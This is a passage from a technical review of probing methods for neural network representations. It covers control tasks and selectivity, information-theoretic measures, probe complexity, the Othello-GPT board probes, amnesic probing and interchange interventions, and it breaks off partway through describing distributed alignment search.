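The "may" in the third step is needed because low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached a good score by memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks also remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, which makes the task unlike the linguistic task it is meant to help interpret. They also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

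High selectivity is evidence against the probe being a look-up table of words, but not against every other way the probe might do work credited to the network. Suppose the activations record each word and its neighbours, and the probe learns that a word between "the" and a verb is usually a noun. The probe is then doing the tagging itself, without memorizing any words. The rule improves its accuracy on the real task but doesn't help on the control task, where the labels don't depend on neighbouring words, so its selectivity goes up.

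Hewitt and Liang's error analysis may include a case of a probe doing its own computation. Their multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the corpus and usually the linear probe labelled it as singular. They suspect that the multilayer probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combined them. A control task doesn't directly measure this kind of computation. Pimentel and colleagues discuss the same errors but argue that the multilayer probe is less likely to mislead, because it is slightly more accurate overall.

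### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to leave the labels alone and change the activations. Their control function $c$ strips an activation $R$ of its context, for example by replacing it with a standard embedding of the word. They then compare how much the original and the stripped version reveal about the tag $T$:

$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

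Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the activation is known. They estimate each $H$ from the prediction loss of the best probe they can train.

For English, the remaining uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fastText word embeddings and 0.23 bits with the language model BERT. The gain of 0.16 bits is about 4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT had a positive gain in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$ and can't contain information that $R$ lacks. The negative figures arise because the probes learned less well from BERT's activations than from the simpler embeddings. On dependency labels, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in every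 language but never above about 12%.

These numbers help to interpret a probe's accuracy, since the word alone provides most of the information needed for part-of-speech tagging. But as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, perfect probes would measure only how much the rest of a sentence helps to determine a word's tag. This is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any network that preserves the sentence.

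Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. They measure selectivity by prediction loss instead of accuracy. A probe's loss on the real task is $H(T \mid R) + K_T$, where $K_T$ is the extra loss due to the probe's imperfections. On a control task with labels $C$, it is $H(C \mid R) + K_C$. Selectivity is then the control loss minus the real loss:

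$$H(C \mid R) + K_C - H(T \mid R) - K_T$$

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the activations. Then $H(C \mid R)$ is a constant, and selectivity is an estimate of $I(T;R)$ whose error, like that of the estimated gain, depends on $K_T - K_C$.

The assumption doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the word determines the label. If the activation identifies the word, then $H(C \mid R) = 0$, and the expression becomes

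$$K_C - H(T \mid R) - K_T$$

The only control term left is $K_C$, the probe's failure to learn the look-up table. Hewitt and Liang set out to measure this failure, so the proof of equivalence leaves out what makes their control task informative.

The experimental support is also thin. Zhu and Rudzicz scored more than 10,000 probe settings with both methods. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. They describe this as strong agreement because it is similar to the correlation between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same method, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But if two versions of one method barely agree, the correlation between them is a poor standard for judging whether two different methods agree. Belinkov nevertheless cites the result as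 showing that the methods are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

### Random labels for each example

Many later studies cite Hewitt and Liang but drop the requirement that control tasks have structure. The survey by Barez and colleagues, for example, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every example gets its own random label, nothing in the training set helps to predict the labels in the test set. A linear probe and a look-up table with unlimited memory would both score at chance. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance and contains no information about the probe's capacity.

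*From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) trained probes to predict one of ten image classes from the intermediate states of an image generator. When the classes were random, the probes could still fit the training examples, so they had plenty of capacity to memorize. Their average accuracy on new examples, however, was 10.03%, against 10% for guessing. The reported selectivity of 40.47 points is therefore almost exactly the accuracy on the real classes (50.50%) minus chance.

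Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, use the same kind of control to rule out probe capacity as an explanation. They trained linear probes on activations from five versions of a vision-language model to predict the correct letter, A to D, for 191 multiple-choice questions. For the control, they assigned each question a random letter and tested the probes on held-out questions. They report selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model answers, and conclude that the result isn't an artefact of the type of probe. But accuracy on the correct letters there ranged from 48.7% to 69.1%, so simply subtracting the 25% expected by chance would give 24 to 44 points.

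Their control also doesn't match the frequencies of the real answers. The random letters were equally likely, but the real answers were A or B about three-quarters of the time, and always answering A would score 37%. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing control tags in proportion to the frequencies of the real tags.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes on label sequences shuffled between inputs. On one task, deciding whether a running count is odd or even, their average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% at every layer, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Control accuracy would stay near 50% for a probe of any size.

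Shuffled labels do have other uses, such as showing how far accuracy can stray from chance in a small dataset. They can also expose a leak between training and test data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends them for that purpose, because if a probe beats chance on random labels, something in the procedure is wrong.

### Current uses and extensions

Some recent studies of part-of-speech tagging follow the original method. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report that a multilayer probe on the language model RoBERTa reached 96% accuracy on the real task and 63% on the control task. This selectivity of 33 points is far above the 4.5 that Hewitt and Liang found for their default multilayer probe, but the two studies used different models, corpora and numbers of tags. Starace and colleagues also trained the control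 probe for only as many steps as the real one had needed, which may have left it less time to memorize.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer in all of them except Igbo. They didn't extend it to their other two tasks, which were classifying news articles by topic and recognizing names of people and places. A topic label applies to a whole article, and each article normally appears only once, so a probe has no repeated item whose label it could memorize. Names often span several words, and it isn't obvious which unit should carry the random label. For both tasks, they compared the trained models with random networks instead.

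Control tasks can use items other than words if those items recur in training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. The average margin was 0.284 with the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score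 is 1.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that its task doesn't need a control because a word's identity doesn't reveal the answer. This is true only if the test words are absent from the probe's training data. "Cheese" always contains three e's, so a probe trained on the word can memorize its count like any other label. If the test words are all new, the best expected accuracy on a control task is chance, so the control is unnecessary.

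*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it beats a control. On a task about object colours, a multilayer probe on one Llama model included the right answer among its ten best guesses 82.4% of the time. The control probe did so 88.2% of the time, and the probes on the other five models also failed to beat their controls. The control prevented six false positives, but the scoring rule may have been the main problem. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses could cover nearly all of them. For the same reason, the failure to beat the controls is weak evidence for the paper's further conclusion that the activations contain no recoverable information about which colour goes with which object.

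Other studies combine random labels with a classifier that never sees the network's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a shuffled-label control and a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the text. The text-only classifier addresses a weakness of selectivity because it can show when surface patterns are enough to predict the property, whether or not those patterns involve memorizing words.

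Braun makes this a formal requirement for detecting benchmark contamination, where a probe classifies test questions by whether a model saw them in training. The two sets of questions may also differ in style or length, so Braun builds the strongest classifier possible from such surface features and subtracts its accuracy from the probe's. In simulations with no contamination, a test based on this difference, with a nominal error rate of 5%, gave false alarms 3% of the time with 96 surface features but 98.8% of the time with 1,200. The larger feature set was harder to learn from limited data, so the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% and the probe looked better by comparison.

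Braun addresses this by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The surface classifier has the same accuracy whichever layer the probe reads, so its accuracy cancels out. The method also needs an estimate of how surface differences alone would affect each layer, and on real language models that estimate proved very noisy. The p-value of the study's one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun took the noise into account.

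## How powerful a probe should be

Selectivity helps compare probes, but it doesn't settle how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers use only linear probes, while Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe one can train.

### The case for simple probes

A simple probe can't compute much by itself. Lee and Kondor (2026) note in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that linear probes are popular because they are hard to confuse with a large network that solves the task on its own.

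Linear probes also resemble the neurons in an MLP layer, each of which begins by taking a weighted sum of the activation. If a linear probe can read a property, a later neuron could read it in one step, although the network may never do so. A linear probe's score is also easy to trace, because an activation is the sum of what earlier components wrote. The score therefore splits into one contribution from each component, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. A multilayer probe's score doesn't split this way.

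None of this guarantees that networks store properties linearly. An early argument for linear probes was that a classifier network's last layer must receive input that a linear classifier can use, but this applies only to the last layer. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites the objection that there is little reason to expect linear structure elsewhere, because training doesn't explicitly reward it. Linear readouts still work in many settings. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls this success surprising and looks for an explanation in the transformer architecture.

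The choice between linear and nonlinear probes sometimes makes little difference to a study's conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate, but with both kinds of probe the same model ranked first, and its accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and an activation $R$:

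$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true probability $p$ of each tag given the activation. A probe provides an approximation $q$, and its average loss is

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The last term is the extra loss due to the probe's errors. It is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

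For English part-of-speech tags, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, apart from sampling error. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would give a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is true but less informative. A better probe always gives a tighter bound. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, there is no reason to prefer a weak probe, and no difference between reading a property from the activations and learning the task.

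The argument then takes an awkward turn. Activations are a function of the sentence, $R = f(S)$. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to data can't increase the information it carries about anything else, so the activations can't tell us more about the tags than the sentence does. If the activations are also a lossless record of the sentence (that is, if $f$ is injective), an inverse function $g$ recovers the sentence. Applying the inequality twice gives

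$$I(T;S) = I\big(T; g(f(S))\big) \le I\big(T; f(S)\big) \le I(T;S)$$

Both ends are the same quantity, so everything between them must equal it. An injective layer therefore holds exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that representations are injective, meaning that no two sentences share a vector. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so if we ignore rounding, two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share one. Under this assumption, a perfect probe would get the same result from every layer of BERT, from an untrained network and from the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and call the search for syntax in such representations "nonsensical" under their definition.

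In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but reject the definition of probing as estimating mutual information. If every possible sentence were assigned its own whole number, that number would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, yet BERT's representation is clearly more useful. Pimentel and colleagues reject the premise behind simple probes, that we can separate what the representation encodes from what the probe learns. They acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, but leave it to others to define "easier". They note that counting a probe's layers would not work as a measure, because even one hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

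### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure ease of extraction by how much the activations help compress the labels. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In the online code, the two agree on a probe architecture, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have arrived. The total is

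$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 q_b(y_j)$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks, and $q_b(y_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the blocks before $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$.

Suppose there are four tags and eight words, sent in blocks of two, two and four, and we compare two representations of the words. One has a clear structure, so the probe learns quickly, but with the other it has to memorize.

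| | First 2 labels | Next 2 labels | Last 4 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear structure | 4 bits | $p = 0.5$: 2 bits | $p = 0.9$: 0.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Memorization | 4 bits | $p = 0.25$: 4 bits | $p = 0.5$: 4 bits | 12 bits |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. Given enough data, the two probes might become equally accurate, but the one that learns more slowly would still have a longer code.

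Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code: real | Code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

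On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Part of the difference in length is inevitable, because any code has to record each word's random tag the first time the word appears, whatever the network represents.

Their other method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. The code gets longer as the weights depart from a prior distribution agreed in advance, so training removes unneeded units. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

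Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word embeddings, while the online codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The online and variational codes didn't always agree. For coreference, or deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for ELMo's second layer than for the random version (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo (56,800 against 54,300).

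Voita and Titov found that code length gave consistent results across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy on the word embeddings gave the wrong ranking in eight of them. But all ten settings used probes with one or two hidden layers. A linear probe would produce a different code, as would a different training procedure or prior. *Pareto Probing* points out that a researcher could even choose the prior to favour a particular probe.

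### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that an observer can use. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

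Usable information is the reduction in loss from seeing $X$, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

In the two-bit network, with all four inputs equally likely, the hidden layer contains 0 bits of usable information about whether $a$ differs from $b$ if $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear probes. A linear probe does best by this measure when it gives both answers a probability of ½. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes small multilayer probes, the hidden layer contains 1 bit of usable information.

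Computation can create usable information, but it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message determines the plain text, so in principle the two are equally informative, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing until someone decrypts it. Similarly, a network layer can contain more usable information about syntax than the raw sentence does. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out for usable information, so probing can again give interesting results.

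That answer depends on $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information becomes mutual information, and the argument for using the strongest probe applies again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and deliberately don't say which choice is correct. Alignment maps raise the same problem. Geiger and colleagues observe that looser constraints on the mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

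Conditional probing uses this theory to measure what an activation adds to a baseline $B$, such as the word's context-free embedding. The usual method trains one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtracts the scores. This can mislead. If a layer encoded only the unusual tags, such as "run" as a noun, it would score worse than the baseline despite containing something new. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the baseline to both probes:

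$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The activation $R$ now has to supply only what $B$ lacks.

They used this method, with linear probes, to compare ELMo's two layers again. By the usual subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the word embeddings and the second 0.16. By conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the first layer's advantage came from information already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa's later layers, the only part-of-speech information that faded was what the embeddings already provided. Conditioning didn't change the pattern for named entities and sentiment.

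### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* argues for training many probes on each representation instead of choosing one. It plots the probes' accuracy against their complexity and keeps each probe for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, up to a set maximum complexity, is a summary score called the Pareto hypervolume.

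Pimentel and colleagues show that neither the most accurate probes nor the simplest ones work well. Using the most accurate probes turns probing into the ordinary engineering task of building a good tagger, while with the simplest probes the best representation is often a one-hot encoding, which records only which word it is. They measured the complexity of linear probes by the nuclear norm, which reflects the overall size of the weights. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both one-hot encodings and fastText embeddings beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity. The comparison may favor the one-hot encodings, because only their vectors were trained along with the probe.

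The task was also too easy, since a look-up table of tags from the training data reached 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language. Pimentel and colleagues therefore turned to full dependency parsing, where the probe must work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. For this task, they measured a probe's complexity by how well it could fit shuffled labels in its own training data, which reveals its capacity to memorize, unlike accuracy on new examples with shuffled labels. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot encodings. In Marathi, BERT was still slightly behind fastText, at 0.25 against 0.27.

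With a Pareto curve, researchers don't have to choose one level of probe complexity, but they still have to choose how to measure it. Measures such as the nuclear norm, the rank of the weights and the ability to memorize can order the same probes differently. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher finds.

### The Othello board

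A network trained on a board game gives an unusually clear test of linear and nonlinear probes. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves such as "E3" and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

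Memorizing games couldn't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate on test games was still only 0.02%. To find out whether the network kept track of the board, which it never saw, they trained a probe for each square to predict whether that square was black, white or empty.

Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7%, but never below 25.4% on the untrained network. Their extra power wasn't enough to work out the board from a record of the moves, so the network must have learned to do most of that during training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

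Nanda and colleagues tried different labels on the same network. Instead of black and white, their probes predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These were the best accuracies at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

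The reason is the XOR problem again. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then

$$c = m \times t$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read $m$ and $t$ separately but can't multiply them. One hidden layer is enough to do so. The successful black-and-white probe was therefore probably doing the last step itself, by combining a linear code for ownership with information about whose turn it was.

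Other evidence favours the relative labels. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's predictions by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to its activations. After the edit, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.72 without it. Editing activations with the nonlinear black-and-white probe had worked almost as well, with 0.12 errors, so successful editing alone couldn't show which labels matched how the network represents the board.

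*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the relative code ("mine" and "theirs"), even in a network with a single layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used conditional probing to check what the activations add to a record of where players placed discs, ignoring flips. Adding the activations didn't improve a linear probe's accuracy for black and white (−0.001), but it raised accuracy by 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs". With the relative labels, the probe therefore finds board information that requires keeping track of flips.

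*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for a second copy of the board. It removed each square's probe directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. The paper concludes that the board representation is unique, but the test rules out only a second linear copy, because the new probe could have missed a nonlinear one.

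Li and colleagues were right that the network tracks the board, and they would have missed it if they had used only linear probes with their original labels. But they wrongly inferred the format of the representation from the type of probe that succeeded. The same inference still appears in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), which states that a significant gap between linear and nonlinear probes would indicate nonlinear representations. But in Othello, the gap came from labels that didn't match the network's variables.

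It isn't always clear which labels are natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

### Features that are not single directions

Even when a linear probe succeeds, the feature may not be a single direction. Suppose a network stores the months as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear probe can identify every month by choosing the one whose direction is closest to the activation. But describing the months as twelve separate directions would leave out that they share two dimensions and that their order around the circle is part of what the network represents.

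*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) looks for such shapes by testing whether distances between activations match those on a shape the researcher proposes. For prompts about cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than the alternatives. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes can decode the board in Othello-GPT, but they treat every combination of square and colour as unrelated, although squares and colours are distinct concepts.

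*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) searched for multidimensional features without labels in the language model Qwen 3.5. It concludes that the dominant concepts are often roughly linear, but the geometry around them isn't. But the results depended on the tool. Five dimensions captured most features well when the tool had a sparsity constraint, while most features used all the available dimensions when it didn't.

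A probe's direction can also differ from the direction in which the network stores a feature. Suppose an activation is

$$h = a\,(10, 1) + b\,(1, 0)$$

To read $a$ without interference from $b$, a probe must use the direction (0, 1), which gives the first coordinate zero weight. The network stores $a$ along (10, 1), which is 84 degrees away. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the reading and storage directions can be almost perpendicular in general, but must be close if both vectors have lengths near 1.

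### Choosing a nonlinear probe

Lee and Kondor try to derive the right family of nonlinear probes from a principle. They consider two models that always produce the same output scores. Under standard conditions, they prove that the final activations of one model are an affine transformation of the other's:

$$h' = Ah + b$$

where $A$ is invertible. A claim about what the models represent shouldn't depend on which of these coordinate systems the researcher happens to get. If a family contains a probe for $h$, it should therefore contain an equivalent probe for $h'$. Lee and Kondor also want the family to be simple, by which they mean that a finite set of basic probes generates all the others as weighted sums. The only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some fixed degree.

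A linear probe is a polynomial probe of degree 1. A quadratic probe, of degree 2, adds products of pairs of coordinates, so it can detect whether two bits $a$ and $b$ differ, since $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 when they do and 0 when they don't. In a synthetic test with two hidden bits mixed into 64 dimensions, linear probes scored 50.1%, which is about chance, and quadratic probes scored 100%.

An ordinary multilayer probe of fixed width can also adapt to new coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem's simplicity requirement excludes it, because adding two such probes generally produces a wider one. The probes that did best in Lee and Kondor's experiments, which multiply just two linear scores, fail the same requirement because a sum of two products usually can't be rewritten as a single product.

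Their main language experiment tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number. On three Pythia language models, linear probes scored between 0.73 and 0.76 and product probes between 0.90 and 0.96, where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model had never processed them together. The model had encoded whether each word was singular or plural, and the probe made the comparison.

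The theorem also does not determine which degree to use, and its argument about coordinates is exact only for the final layer. Lee and Kondor note that the middle layers, where most probing happens, may have different symmetries that allow richer families of probes.

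## Testing use by intervention

Even a well-chosen probe can't show whether a network uses the information the probe reads, because probes observe activations without changing them. For example, a probe can read the idle bit $b$ in the two-bit network even though the network doesn't use it. To test for use, researchers have to change something and compare the results. They can change the task the network trains on or its activations while it runs.

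### Properties the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) changed the task. They trained networks on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, the standard dataset, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, a network can't use it to tell the answers apart. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on unrestricted MultiNLI samples of matching size.

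They then trained a probe with 200 hidden units to read each property from the network's vector for a whole sentence. The words that give the property away differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorizing them couldn't help. These are the accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, in per cent, where guessing would give 50:

| Property | Varied in the network's training | Constant in the network's training |
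|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across four network designs, making a property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When networks trained on all of MultiNLI started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, whether tense varied in training made little difference, with accuracies of 63.8% and 63.1% on the smaller datasets.

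The filtering probably left in some present-tense sentences, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted sentences with an automatic parser, and their method agreed with the original probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time. They also used an artificial task that avoids this problem. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and one string "implied" another if both began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this noise, perhaps because they had less room for it.

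### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes a more direct test, which removes a property from the activations of a trained network and measures the damage. The removal works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's directions.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until the latest one is within a point of always guessing the most common label.

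Elazar and colleagues applied this to the final activations of BERT, just before the layer that predicts words. Deleting hundreds of directions could lower accuracy whatever they contain, so one control deletes the same number of random directions. Another control restores the property by attaching the correct label to each stripped activation and retraining the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the drop.

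BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The last three columns give its accuracy afterwards, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
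| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe can find the ends of phrases quite well, but removing that information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions. Probe accuracy showed no significant correlation with the drop in prediction accuracy, though with only six properties, the test could detect only a very strong correlation.

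The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting the same number at random is almost as harmful.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy before removal was about 57%. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may make slight use of this information when the word is hidden. For dependency labels, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%, which provides no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

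Expressivity matters here too, because the method can remove only what its linear classifiers detect. If the property survives in a nonlinear form, a later layer might still use it, and the output would stay the same. The deletion can also remove correlated properties. Even a correct negative result applies only to one place in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest, for example, that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

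### Swapping a variable

Removing a property can show that it matters, but not how the network uses it. Interchange interventions test the more specific hypothesis that the network computes its answer through particular intermediate variables.

Take hierarchical equality, the task of the child who compared two pairs of items. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and the obvious algorithm compares within each pair first:

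$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

A bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network built by hand. In a simplified version for inputs of 0 and 1, the hidden units are

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

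and the later layers answer "true" if $u_1 + u_2 = u_3 + u_4$. The first two units are both 0 exactly when the first pair matches, so they should correspond to $B_1$.

To test this, we choose a base input, (0, 1, 1, 1), and a source input, (1, 1, 0, 1). One pair matches in each, so the correct output for both is "false". If we replace $B_1$ in the base run with its value from the source run, both $B_1$ and $B_2$ are 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". In the network, the hidden units are (0, 1, 0, 0) for the base and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the source. Copying the first two units from the source into the base run gives (0, 0, 0, 0), and the network outputs "true", as predicted. This output can't have come directly from the source run, because the output there was "false".

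Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) over all such swaps is 100% when we match $B_1$ to $u_1$ and $u_2$ together. If we match $B_1$ to $u_1$ alone, the network agrees with the algorithm in 21 of the 32 combinations of base and source, an IIA of about 66%.

When the variables don't line up with neurons, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation that separates them:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates will stand for each variable.
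2. Start with a random rotation.
3. Draw a base and a source input, and work out the algorithm's answer after a swap.
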